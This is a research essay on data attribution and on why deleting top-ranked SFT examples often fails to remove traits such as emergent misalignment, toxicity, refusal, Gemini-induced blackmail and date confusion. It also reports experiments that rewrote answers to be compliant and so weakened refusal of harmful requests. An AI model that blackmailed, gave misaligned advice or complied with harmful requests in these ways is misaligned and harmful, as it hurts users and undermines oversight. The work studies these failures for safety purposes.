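For their positive control, Rosser and Lee used the mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary chats. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses the same kind of advice because it had produced the strongest misalignment in earlier experiments with several sets of bad data. The advice is only subtly bad. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes one version that recommends investing emergency funds in volatile assets and borrowing to speculate.

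Rosser and Lee deleted the 6,000 documents that each method ranked highest and retrained. Each model then answered eight questions 100 times, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Method of removal | Bad documents removed | Bad documents left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 (50.3%) | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 (70.8%) | 1,751 | 12.15% |
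| Activation similarity | 4,058 (67.6%) | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 (76.4%) | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 (97.3%) | 163 | 0.00% |
| Known source | 6,000 (100%) | 0 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe removed all or most of the misalignment, and activation similarity did much better than random removal. EK-FAC hardly did. With 800 answers per model, the standard error of the difference between EK-FAC and random removal is

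$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1394\times0.8606+0.1215\times0.8785}{800}}\approx0.017,$$

or 1.7 points. The difference itself is 1.8 points, about one standard error, which chance can easily produce. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula leaves out noise between training runs and treats repeated answers to one question as independent. The published rates also aren't multiples of 1/800, so the judge probably excluded some answers.

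EK-FAC found more of the bad documents than activation similarity did, but the model retrained without its top-ranked documents gave misaligned answers twice as often. The 6-point gap is about four standard errors, too large for answer sampling to explain. If only the number of remaining bad documents mattered, the EK-FAC model's misalignment rate would be roughly 5%, between the rates for the probe and activation models, but it was 12.15%.

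One possible reason is that some bad documents cause much more misalignment than others, as Kowal and colleagues observed, and EK-FAC missed the worst ones. The deleted documents may also have included ordinary chats that were reducing the misalignment. Or one of the two training runs may have had an unusual result, which retraining with new seeds would reveal. In any case, as in Jiao and colleagues' tests with unsafe chats, the share of bad documents among the top-ranked ones doesn't reliably predict the effect of deleting those top-ranked documents.

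The judge and the probe passed this control, so their failures on the broad traits probably have something to do with those traits. EK-FAC didn't pass, so its failures could equally come from the implementation or the choice of target function. Kowal and colleagues reduced misalignment with EK-FAC scores on similar mixtures in which half the data was bad, so the method can work on such data. The control was easier than the main experiment in one respect, because Rosser and Lee deleted half the data in the control and at most a quarter in the main experiment.

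### Training on code alone

Rosser and Lee then trained the mid-trained model on a single category of SFT data, either coding problems or reasoning and science problems. Every trait except refusal still appeared, although bold type and validation of feelings were weaker than after training on the full sample. After SFT on coding problems alone, the model still argued both sides and leaned liberal.

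Training on code alone removes all the conversations about politics, ethics and personal distress, which is far more than the top 25% of any ranking. If a trait survives that, removing the top examples from even a perfect ranking would probably have failed too, so the scorers aren't the only problem. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports a similar failure in Gemini, where dropping the prompts most closely tied to a trait had almost no effect.

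Refusal, by contrast, didn't increase when the model trained on a single category, which suggests that the model needs particular examples to learn it. To test this, Rosser and Lee added the top 25% of examples from the judge's and the probe's refusal rankings to the coding data. The retrained model refused again, and more often than the model trained on the sample without its top 10%.

These examples are therefore enough to produce refusal in a model that would otherwise not have learned it. Adding about 6,250 random examples from the sample to the coding data instead would strengthen the evidence by showing how much the ranking contributed, since the random examples would also include some refusals.

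### What the starting model could already do

Mid-training makes the results harder to interpret. Olmo 3's mid-training covers 100 billion tokens, focused on maths, code, instructions and reasoning. It includes Tulu 3, an older collection of instruction data that the developers also used to build the SFT set. The mid-trained model may therefore have learned a trait from examples closely related to those that Rosser and Lee deleted.

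For this reason, they repeated some experiments from the checkpoint before mid-training. This model needed four times as much training to behave coherently as an assistant, but showed mostly the same traits. They tested removal for arguing both sides and validating feelings. It worked somewhat better than with the mid-trained model, especially for validating feelings at the 10% level, but still less well than they had expected. Part of the improvement may just reflect worse answers overall. When they trained the earlier checkpoint on a single category, the traits fell short of the full-sample traits by more than they had with the mid-trained model. Mid-training therefore seems to explain part of the coding result.

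A related objection concerns what fine-tuning changed in the first place. The mid-trained model gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time, and a model that wanders off a question can hardly argue both sides of it. Fine-tuning could have raised the trait scores simply by getting the model to answer. Rosser and Lee checked this in three ways:

- They started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay, ", a common opening in its own reasoning.
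- They compared only those answers from the two models that the judge rated as usable.
- They cut off answers from the published SFT model just before the trait appeared and had both that model and the mid-trained model continue them.

The first two changes narrowed the gap for every trait and closed it for some, but a clear gap remained for bold type, refusal and validating feelings. In the third test, the mid-trained model continued most answers with the same trait, and Rosser and Lee concluded that SFT had taught only refusal and validating feelings.

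This changes the count of failures considerably, because we shouldn't expect removing SFT examples to undo a trait that the mid-trained model already had. On Rosser and Lee's reading, two of the seven traits were fair tests of removal, and it worked for one of them. The earlier checkpoint doesn't show whether this reading is right, because it gave usable answers only 0.6% of the time, too rarely for the same checks.

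Rosser and Lee suspect that SFT mostly brings out assistant characters that had already formed in mid-training. They also consider it possible that the model learns the traits a little at a time from the whole data set. One commenter had seen something similar in experiments on hidden generalisation, where a preference persisted after the experimenters removed every sample that seemed likely to cause it. The commenter proposed that features spread across the text make a whole character more likely, and that the trait comes with the character. One of the team replied that slight differences in meaning might explain those experiments, and that an expert on the subject could perhaps find these differences in every document.

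### The small run and the disputed bold type

The small run also calls for caution because its model gave usable answers only half as often as the published model. Full training might teach habits that the small run only brought out, and removing the sources of those habits might then have an effect. But the small sample contains few near-duplicates, which should have made removal easier. If a trait survives in the sample because many different documents support it, it should also survive in the full data, which contain many more such documents.

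Readers also questioned the scope of the title, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, and one of the team agreed that the work isn't relevant to pre-training. Filtering pre-training data can work well for specific knowledge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered out material on biological risks, and the resulting models still did noticeably worse on a test of that knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of papers about it.

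In the most direct challenge, Rosser and Lee stripped the training documents of the asterisks that mark bold text, kept the documents themselves, and retrained. The share of answers with bold type didn't fall. If this result holds, it is strong evidence against any filter for bold type, because it didn't depend on a scorer finding the right examples.

A commenter attempted a quick replication with Claude's help and found that removing bold type from what they considered the right data reduced the model's use of it. The commenter believed that Rosser and Lee had changed only the coding data, but Rosser and Lee's post describes removing every marker from the training data. If the commenter is right, the original test left most of the visible examples of bold type in place. In the original, fine-tuning raised the share of answers with bold type from 29% to 96%. In the replication, the share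 was already 69% before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could account for much less of the habit.

The commenter warned that the replication could be subtly wrong and asked for the code. For now, the bold-text experiment is weak evidence for either side. Counting the bold markers in the altered data and in the answers would easily settle the disagreement.

### Toxic text in models trained from scratch

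An experiment on toxicity avoids the complication of an earlier training stage. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, from scratch on one billion tokens of web text. They then looked for the training examples that made it produce insults, threats and other toxic text.

Their target function was the average log-likelihood of toxic completions. They first tried the model's own completions, but these were toxic too rarely and in too few ways, so they used completions from a public benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts, that a classifier rated as toxic. They computed influence scores with EK-FAC, removed the top-ranked 1% to 50% of training examples, and retrained from scratch.

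Coalson and colleagues measured toxicity on other prompts from the benchmark, with 25 completions per prompt. They report the highest toxicity score for each prompt, averaged across prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of it lowered toxicity by 33%, but perplexity rose by 21% and accuracy on a word prediction test fell by 13%. They concluded that standard influence functions don't work for this purpose.

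Coalson and colleagues report no random removals, so the experiment can't show how much the ranking contributed to the small reductions. The second measure, the share of prompts with a toxic completion, may also understate those reductions. If all prompts were equally likely to produce toxic completions, a fall from 56% to 37.5% of prompts would mean the share of toxic completions fell from about 3.2% to 1.9%, a reduction of over 40%. The ranking still did worse than a simpler filter. When the researchers replaced the examples flagged by the toxicity classifier with clean text, the share of prompts with a toxic completion fell from 56.0% to 30.4%, with no loss of fluency as measured by perplexity. The classifier had an advantage because it was also used to judge the completions. But its result shows that changing the data could reduce toxicity substantially, so the influence ranking must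 have missed examples that mattered.

#### Changing the scores and the training

Coalson and colleagues blame two features of the standard scores. High-scoring documents often contain common harmless tokens, such as punctuation, that make any text more likely. A single score per document also hides a short toxic passage in a long harmless text. They therefore scored each token $x_{ij}$, the $j$-th in document $i$, and subtracted the influence on harmless completions:

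$$S_{ij}=-(\bar g_{\text{tox}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x_{ij},\theta).$$

Here $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average gradients of the log-likelihood for toxic and harmless completions. Selecting the highest-scoring tokens directly still didn't work well. The final method first ranks documents by how many of their tokens score in the top 1% and by the sum of those scores. It then selects these top-scoring tokens, with one neighbour on each side, until it has 2% of the training tokens.

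The second change is in the training itself. Instead of leaving out the selected tokens $T_i$, Coalson and colleagues penalise the model for predicting them:

$$-\sum_{j\notin T_i}\log p(x_{ij})+\lambda\sum_{j\in T_i}\log p(x_{ij}).$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ drops the selected tokens from the loss, which is a form of filtering, while setting $\lambda=1$ trains the model to make them less likely. The table shows the effects on Pythia-410M, a larger model in the same family.

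| Training | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5% | 20.80 |
| Classifier filter on whole examples | 33.4% | 20.60 |
| Standard influence scores, with penalty | 43.4% | 21.04 |
| Improved selection, tokens ignored | 26.3% | 20.78 |
| Improved selection, with penalty | 8.5% | 21.88 |

Both changes helped, but toxicity fell substantially even without the penalty. In Coalson and colleagues' own table, ignoring the selected tokens cut toxicity by more than half and left perplexity unchanged, although their conference slides call filtering these tokens ineffective. It also did better than the classifier filter, even though the same classifier judged the results. The first experiment therefore failed because of how it scored and selected text, and removal worked with better influence scores.

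The penalty harms some models more than others. It raised perplexity from 17.8 to 23.0 on Llama-3.2-1B, and values of $\lambda$ above 1 made training unstable on Pythia-410M. The penalty also makes the experiment less useful as a test of attribution, because influence scores predict what happens when the model trains without some text, while the penalty trains it against that text. The penalty could teach a model to avoid insults even if deleting those insults would have changed little.

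### Which claim a failed removal refutes

The Olmo 3 experiments are good evidence that deleting the top 10% or 25% of these rankings does not weaken a broad trait noticeably more than deleting random examples. Coalson and colleagues' first experiment is weaker evidence for a similar conclusion about toxicity, because it had no random baseline. A developer who wants to remove such a trait has little reason to rely on these rankings without retraining to check.

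Influence scores also predict the size of an effect. If removing the top-ranked examples has no measurable effect on the trait, this contradicts the scores only if the predicted effect was large enough to detect. In the earlier example, the top 10% of examples had an average influence score of 2, so deleting them should lower the trait score by 8 points. If their average influence score were 0.5, the trait score should fall by only 2 points, and a test with 100 answers per model would not detect the drop even if every influence score were exact. Summing the EK-FAC scores of the deleted examples would show whether the predicted drop was large enough to detect, and it requires no further training.

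Neither study reports the value of the target function $f$ for the models it retrained after removal, so EK-FAC may have predicted the change in $f$ correctly. Neither study computed an LDS, which could be positive even when the trait survives the removal of its top-ranked examples.

A trait can survive the removal of its top-ranked examples even if all their scores have the right sign. For example, a document that tells a user their feelings are valid may well push the model towards saying so, as a positive score predicts. Deleting that document and the rest of the top 10% can still leave the habit intact if other documents push the same way or the starting model already has the habit.

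## Finding out why a removal changed nothing

When deleting the top-ranked examples weakens a trait no more than deleting random ones, there are five main explanations. The test may have too little statistical power, or the ranking may be wrong. The remaining examples may substitute for the deleted ones. The starting model may already have the trait, so that almost any fine-tuning brings it out. Or deleting even the right examples may be too weak an intervention. Several of these can be true at once, but they would lead to different results in further experiments.

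### Power and ranking errors

A confidence interval for the difference from random removal is more informative than a verdict of "no effect", because the experimenter can compare it with the predicted effect. Suppose the influence scores predict that deleting the top 10% of examples will lower the trait score by 8 points more than random deletion does, and the measured difference is 1 point. With 100 answers from one model per condition, the 95% interval is about −13 to 15 points even without noise between training runs, so the prediction could be exactly right. With eight runs per condition, 1,570 answers per run and 3 points of noise between runs, the interval is about −2 to 4 points. That excludes 8, so some step between the scores and the trait must be wrong.

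Ratings from a judge or a probe don't predict how large an effect a removal will have. Before retraining, the experimenter should therefore choose the smallest effect worth detecting, and count a null result as informative only if the interval around the measured effect excludes an effect of that size.

The experimenter can test whether the ranking is the problem by deleting examples chosen in some other way. In Rosser and Lee's positive control, deleting the bad documents by their known source eliminated the misalignment, while deleting the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest barely beat random deletion. Removal could work on that data, so the problem was the EK-FAC ranking. If a trait has no known source, the experimenter can mix a few hundred labelled examples of some unusual trait into the same SFT data, then check whether the method ranks them near the top and whether deleting its top-ranked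 examples removes the planted trait. This is harder than the usual control because the planted examples have to stand out from the real data.

Another check requires no retraining. The experimenter splits the target answers into two halves and ranks the training examples separately with each. Two random lists of 2,500 examples out of 25,000 would share about 250. If the top 2,500 from each ranking share little more than that, the scores mostly reflect the wording of particular target answers. A large overlap is less conclusive, because both rankings have the same approximation errors.

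### When examples substitute for one another

A removal can also fail when the ranking is perfect. Call a training example a carrier if it teaches the trait, and suppose that after training on $k$ carriers, the share of answers that show the trait is

$$r(k)=1-e^{-k/500}.$$

The first few hundred carriers raise the trait's rate substantially, and later ones add less and less because the trait is already frequent. With 5,000 carriers, the rate is 99.995%. Deleting 2,500 of them lowers it by 0.67 points, to 99.33%. No evaluation of ordinary size would detect that change, even though every deleted example was a true carrier.

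| Carriers left | Trait rate | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 99.995% | – |
| 2,500 | 99.33% | 0.67 |
| 1,500 | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 13.5 |
| 500 | 63.2% | 36.8 |
| 250 | 39.3% | 60.6 |
| 0 | 0% | 100 |

Suppose these carriers are a fifth of a data set of 25,000 examples. Deleting the top 25% of a perfect ranking removes all 5,000 carriers, and the trait disappears. A good but imperfect ranking might have 60% of the carriers in its top 25%, compared with 25% for a random ranking. Deleting that top quarter leaves 2,000 carriers and a trait rate of 98.2%. The removal test would make this ranking look worthless because the rate falls by less than 2 points, even though the ranking is much better than chance.

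An exact influence function would have predicted only a small effect here. If the target function is the trait rate, the slope at 5,000 carriers is $e^{-10}/500$, and the first-order prediction for deleting 2,500 carriers is a fall of 0.02 percentage points. The actual fall is about 30 times as large but still negligible. An experimenter who summed the scores before retraining could therefore see that this removal can't visibly change the rate, but couldn't see this from the ratings of a judge that gives every carrier a 5.

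#### Making the hidden effect visible

The effect of deleting carriers is much easier to see in the log-odds, $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$. Deleting 2,500 carriers lowers the log-odds from 10.0 to 5.0, while deleting 2,500 random examples, of which about 500 are carriers, lowers them only to 9.0. Answers without the trait become about 150 times as common after the targeted deletion but are still under 1% of the total. Sampling a few hundred answers would miss this change, but the experimenter can detect it from the model's probabilities, by taking prompts where answers with and without the trait diverge at a particular token and comparing the probabilities of the two tokens in each retrained model.

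Adding examples to data that contain no carriers is another way to expose substitution, because the trait rate rises fastest when the first carriers are added. Adding 250 true carriers raises the rate from 0 to 39%. Adding 250 random examples from the full data set, about 50 of which are carriers, raises it to 10%. Deleting the same 250 true carriers from the full data would make no visible difference. Rosser and Lee ran a test of this kind when they added top-ranked refusal examples to coding data, but they did not compare the result with adding random examples.

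Real traits need not follow an exponential curve. Training on several numbers of top-ranked examples shows roughly the shape of the curve and whether the full data set lies on its flat part.

### Group effects and the most influential set

In the example above, all carriers were equally useful and the ranking put them first. Substitution can also distort the ranking, because a score estimates the effect of reducing one example's weight while all its near-duplicates stay in the data.

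Koh and colleagues built their groups of training points to make summed influence as inaccurate as possible. Some groups shared feature values, some were clusters of similar inputs or similar gradients, and some contained the points with the largest scores. The sums usually understated the effects, and a better estimate recomputes the curvature after the group has gone:

$$\Delta\theta_S=\Big(\sum_{z\notin S}\nabla^2L(z,\theta^\star)+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_{z\in S}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star),$$

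where $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters. This is one step of Newton's method, and on most of their data sets it closely matched the results of retraining. If $S$ contains every example that constrains some direction, the curvature in that direction becomes small and the predicted move becomes large. The estimate needs a new inverse for each group, however, so an experimenter can't obtain it by adding up scores for single examples.

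The $k$ examples with the highest scores therefore may not be the $k$ whose joint removal has the largest effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that choosing by score can fail even in linear regression, and even when each score is the exact effect of removing that point alone. They describe two ways it fails.

They call the first one amplification. The leverage $h$ of a data point is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the fitted value at that point depends on the point's own label. If the data contain $c$ identical copies of a point, each with leverage $h$, then

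$$\frac{\text{effect of deleting all }c\text{ copies}}{\text{effect of deleting one copy}}=\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

Removing ten copies that each have a leverage of 0.09 has 91 times the effect of removing one, whereas adding up the ten single effects would give only 10 times. A ranking by single effects may therefore place the cluster below isolated points whose individual effects are slightly larger. In the same way, a large family of similar documents that together influence a trait could rank in the middle of the list because each one is replaceable, while unusual documents that together have little effect rank at the top.

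In cancellation, deleting either of two points alone has a positive effect on the target, but deleting the second after the first moves the target back, so deleting both changes it less than deleting just one.

Hu and colleagues also studied an adaptive method, which deletes the point with the highest score, refits the model, computes new scores and repeats. They proved that it solves the two-point cancellation case if the most influential single point belongs to the best pair. On data about the strength of concrete, a waveform classification task and handwritten digits, it found sets with larger average effects than a single ranking did, at every set size they tried. It doesn't fix amplification, because the first point it deletes is outside the cluster and it never puts a point back.

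Retraining a language model after each deletion is infeasible, but the experimenter can delete examples in blocks. To remove 2,500 examples, one could delete 500, retrain, compute new scores, and repeat for a total of five rounds. This takes four more training runs and four more rounds of scoring per seed than deleting them all at once. To deal with amplification, it would be better to cluster the examples first and delete whole clusters.

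According to the same paper, every example gets a score of zero if the gradient of the target function is zero. For a trait that appears in nearly every answer, the gradient can come close to zero. The true scores of examples with and without the trait then differ so little that small errors in the approximation may determine how they rank.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the single ranking step but add a term for pairs of examples. Let $u_S=\sum_{z\in S}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star)$, and let $H_f$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the target function. Their estimate is

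$$f(\theta_{-S})-f(\theta^\star)\approx\frac1N\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top u_S+\frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\,u_S.$$

The first term is the usual sum. The second adds one contribution for each pair of examples in $S$. When $f$ is a loss with positive curvature, a pair's contribution is positive if the two examples move the parameters in directions that affect the target similarly, and negative if their effects are opposed. On six combinations of data and model, from logistic regression to a small image network, the estimate with both terms tracked retraining better than the usual sum did.

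They also used the pair term to choose instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B, penalising each candidate for its similarity to those already chosen. This method beat the other selection methods on five of seven tasks, in a setting where data selected by ordinary influence scores was worse than randomly sampled data. In their experiments on small models, the examples selected by ordinary scores came mostly from a few classes, which fits the view that top-ranked examples tend to be redundant.

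The correction is only partial because the matrix $H$ still describes the full training set, so the estimate leaves out the change in curvature that Koh and colleagues' Newton step includes. Even an exact second-order expansion can underestimate the effect of large removals. In the example with 5,000 carriers, it predicts that deleting half of them lowers the trait rate by 0.08 points instead of 0.02, but the true drop is 0.67 points.

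### A trait that any fine-tuning brings out

Deleting carriers of a trait may have no effect because other carriers substitute for them, or because the model had the trait before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on data with no carriers can help distinguish these explanations. If the model learns the trait from interchangeable carriers, the trait should not appear. If the starting model already has the trait, almost any data that teach it to answer as an assistant should bring the trait out. In Olmo 3, arguing both sides appeared after training on code alone, which suggests that the starting model already had this trait.

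It is hard to be sure that a data set has no carriers of the trait. Even in a data set of only code, the explanations may show the trait faintly, and training only on code also changes the topics, answer lengths and variety of prompts. A cleaner comparison keeps the prompts and replaces the answers with those of another model that lacks the trait.

### Swapping the answers in Gemini's fine-tuning data

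Researchers at Google DeepMind made this comparison in June 2026. They had reason to look at SFT in particular, because Google DeepMind had reported in an earlier post that versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro with only pre-training and SFT scored much like the production models on many safety tests, including alignment dilemmas, unsafe answers and cheating on programming tasks. The team cautioned that this may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

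In the new experiments, answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro produced date confusion (doubt that the year was 2026) and blackmail in Gemini 3 Flash, while the original Olmo answers to the same 10,000 prompts mostly did not. The team measured date confusion with 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026.

The same general pattern held for answers from two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The more a teacher (the model that wrote the answers) showed a trait, the more the student did, though the teachers scored higher than their students for date confusion and lower for blackmail.

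The team then mixed the two sets of answers, choosing at random which prompts got Gemini's answer and which got Olmo's. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. The blackmail results were noisier, and blackmail seemed to require fewer Gemini answers. These mixtures are a random baseline for swapping answers on selected prompts.

#### Swapping compared with dropping

They chose the selected sets by guessing which prompts might matter. One set contained the 734 prompts for which either model's answer mentioned a date, and another the 540 for which either answer involved role-play. For date confusion with the date prompts, and for blackmail with the role-play prompts, the results had the same pattern:

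| Answers on the selected prompts | Answers on the other prompts | Trait after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| Prompts dropped | Gemini | Almost as strong as without dropping |

Swapping the answers on 5–7% of the prompts removed the trait, but dropping the same prompts did almost nothing. As the post says, these prompt sets are sufficient, since Gemini's answers on them produce the trait even when all the other answers come from Olmo. The post also calls them necessary, but when they are dropped, the model still acquires the trait from Gemini's answers to the other 9,000 or so prompts.

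Dropping the date prompts leaves few examples of how to treat a date in 2026, and the model generalises from the rest of Gemini's answers. Swapping Gemini's answers to those prompts for Olmo's gives it 734 direct examples of dealing with dates without Gemini's doubts. Swapping therefore both removes and adds examples, and the added ones evidently account for most of its effect.

None of the other selected sets affected date confusion more than a random swap of the same size would, but almost all of them affected blackmail. Adding Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts, all requests from a safety data set that one of the models refused, raised the blackmail rate. The team suspects that Gemini's willingness to role-play leads to blackmail and that many parts of the data transfer this willingness. The blackmail results are noisy and come from several sets chosen by guesswork, so the 89-prompt result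 needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

#### Seven hypotheses

The post begins with seven hypotheses about why filtering SFT data fails. The table sets them against the results for date confusion and blackmail.

| Hypothesis | What the results suggest |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait escape the filter, and the model generalises from them | Still possible |
| The model infers from the SFT answers as a whole that it is the kind of assistant that has the trait | Still possible |
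| Subliminal learning: a model picks up traits from unrelated text written by a model with the same initial parameters | Unlikely, since teacher and student had different initial parameters |
| Some SFT data call up a Gemini character that formed in pre-training | Simple versions are unlikely, since the traits responded differently to the same changes |
| The prompts leave the tested behaviour open, and the model falls back on its pre-training | Unlikely, since the same prompts gave different results with different answers |
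| Certain prompts make the model generalise strangely, whatever the answers | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Pre-training fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Unlikely, since Olmo's answers largely removed it |

The experiments don't show which of the two surviving hypotheses is right. The team regards the smooth rise in date confusion as mild evidence that the model infers a whole character, but mild examples scattered through Gemini's answers would also produce a smooth rise. One test would be to have another model rewrite any passage in the remaining Gemini answers that expresses even slight doubt about dates, then drop the date prompts as before. If date confusion persisted, mild examples would be a less plausible cause.

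The hypotheses about prompts are still open for the third trait, distress after repeated criticism, which hardly depended on the teacher.

The team also explains that ordinary attribution suits such cases poorly because it usually estimates the effect of removing a small amount of data. That works for a behaviour that depends on a few examples, but not for one that any sufficiently large subset can cause.

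### Rewriting the answers of influential examples

The Gemini team picked prompts by guesswork. In their study of abstention, published in September 2026, Luo and colleagues used influence scores instead.

They ranked the SFT examples with EK-FAC for each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and selected 1,600, or 2.5% of the data, from each end of the ranking. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers, and retrained. To encourage abstention, they replaced each answer with one of 80 general statements of uncertainty. To discourage it, they used one of 20 statements of willingness to help. They applied the same changes to random examples for comparison.

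According to the scores, deleting the top examples should weaken abstention and doubling their weight should strengthen it, while the same changes to the bottom examples should have the opposite effects. The actual effects were weak, varied during training, didn't reliably exceed those of random changes, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Larger weights and larger deletions didn't produce steadily larger effects either.

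Rewriting worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the rewriting that encouraged it.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
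| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The opposite rewriting lowered abstention, again by more than the same rewriting of random examples did. Both effects generally grew as the number of rewritten examples rose from 800 to 3,200.

Some of the gain came from the models abstaining too readily. In OLMo 2 7B, 77% of abstentions were on unanswerable questions before any rewriting. That share fell to 73% after rewriting random examples, 71% after rewriting the top-ranked ones, and 68% after rewriting the bottom-ranked ones. But the gains varied by type of question. They were largest on the two types in the target function, questions with unknown answers and questions with false premises. On questions that lacked context, rewriting influential examples often did less than rewriting random ones.

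Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern, with exceptions, when they tested refusal of harmful requests on OLMo 2 7B. On HarmBench, where a higher score is safer, the original model scored 0.84, and deleting examples from either end of the ranking gave about 0.83. Replacing the answers with compliant ones lowered the score to 0.42 for the top-ranked examples, 0.58 for the bottom-ranked ones and 0.63 for random ones. Choosing top-ranked examples had little advantage over choosing random ones on the harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, where rewriting them lowered the scores to 0.33 and 0.35 respectively.

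#### Why this doesn't validate the scores as predictions

An influence score describes the effect of changing the weight of an example with its original answer. Write $(x,y)$ for a prompt and its original answer, and $y'$ for the new answer. To first order, deleting the example and rewriting it change the target function by

$$\Delta f_{\text{delete}}=-\frac1N I_f(x,y),\qquad \Delta f_{\text{rewrite}}=\frac1N\big[I_f(x,y')-I_f(x,y)\big].$$

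Rewriting an example combines the effect of deleting it with the influence of a new answer, which was not in the data when the experimenter computed the ranking. Suppose a bottom-ranked example has a score of −2 and its new answer would have a score of 18. Deletion should then raise $f$ by $2/N$ and rewriting by $20/N$, so only a tenth of the rewriting effect depends on the original score. If that score were really +2, deletion would lower $f$, but rewriting would still raise it by $16/N$, so a rewrite can succeed even when the estimated score has the wrong sign.

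Luo and colleagues make the same distinction and don't present rewriting as a test of the influence prediction. Their results support a different claim, that changing the answer to a prompt with a large score has an unusually strong effect on the trait. Both ends of the ranking were good targets for rewriting. On OLMo 2 1B, ranking by absolute score, which discards the sign, was one of the two best ways to choose examples. It did better than TRAK, gradient products, loss or a probe for unanswerable questions, although when the rewriting discouraged abstention, the probe had a stronger effect early in training. Examples chosen with a ranking computed on OLMo 2 1B were also effective rewriting targets for the other three models.

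The sign may still be somewhat informative. Rewriting a bottom-ranked example to encourage abstention should help more than rewriting a top-ranked one, because it also removes an answer that discouraged abstention. Three of the four models fit this expectation, but Gemma clearly doesn't.

The weak deletion results don't refute the influence scores, because the predicted effect may have been too small to detect. If the scores are normally distributed and nats convert to trait points as in the earlier examples, deleting the top 2.5% should lower the trait score by only about 2.7 points. Effects in the wrong direction are better evidence against the influence scores if they recur with new seeds.

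### Choosing the next test

The table lists patterns an experimenter may find after a failed removal. Checks that reuse existing scores and models come first because they take the least compute. "Carrier-free data" means data in which neither a search nor a judge finds the trait.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The interval for the difference from random removal includes both zero and the predicted effect | Too little power | Add training runs, then answers |
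| The summed scores predict a change too small to detect | Too small a removal, or a trait so frequent that its scores are near zero | Delete a larger share, or use log-odds as the target function |
| Two halves of the target answers give very different rankings | A wrong ranking | Use more target answers, or a direction for the trait as the target |
| The target function falls as predicted, but the trait score doesn't | A poor target function | Contrast answers with and without the trait |
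| Deleting a known or planted source works, but deleting the top-ranked examples doesn't | A wrong ranking | Check the scores against the PBRF, or try another method |
| The trait rate stays the same, but its log-odds fall more than after random removal | Substitution | Delete larger shares or whole clusters, and recompute the scores between rounds |
| The trait is absent after training on carrier-free data and returns when top-ranked examples are added, more than with random ones | Substitution | Vary the number added to find where the curve flattens |
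| The trait appears after training on carrier-free data | A trait already in the starting model | Measure it in earlier checkpoints, and repeat an earlier training stage |
| Swapping or rewriting answers changes the trait more than the same change to random examples, but deletion does nothing | Deletion is too weak, and other examples fill the gap | Swap the answers in larger sets, and search the remaining answers for mild versions of the trait |
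| Rewriting random examples works just as well | The new answers cause the change, and the ranking adds nothing | Try another ranking with the same new answers |
| Replacing all the answers with those of a model without the trait leaves it unchanged | The prompts or the starting model | Change the prompts and the starting model separately |
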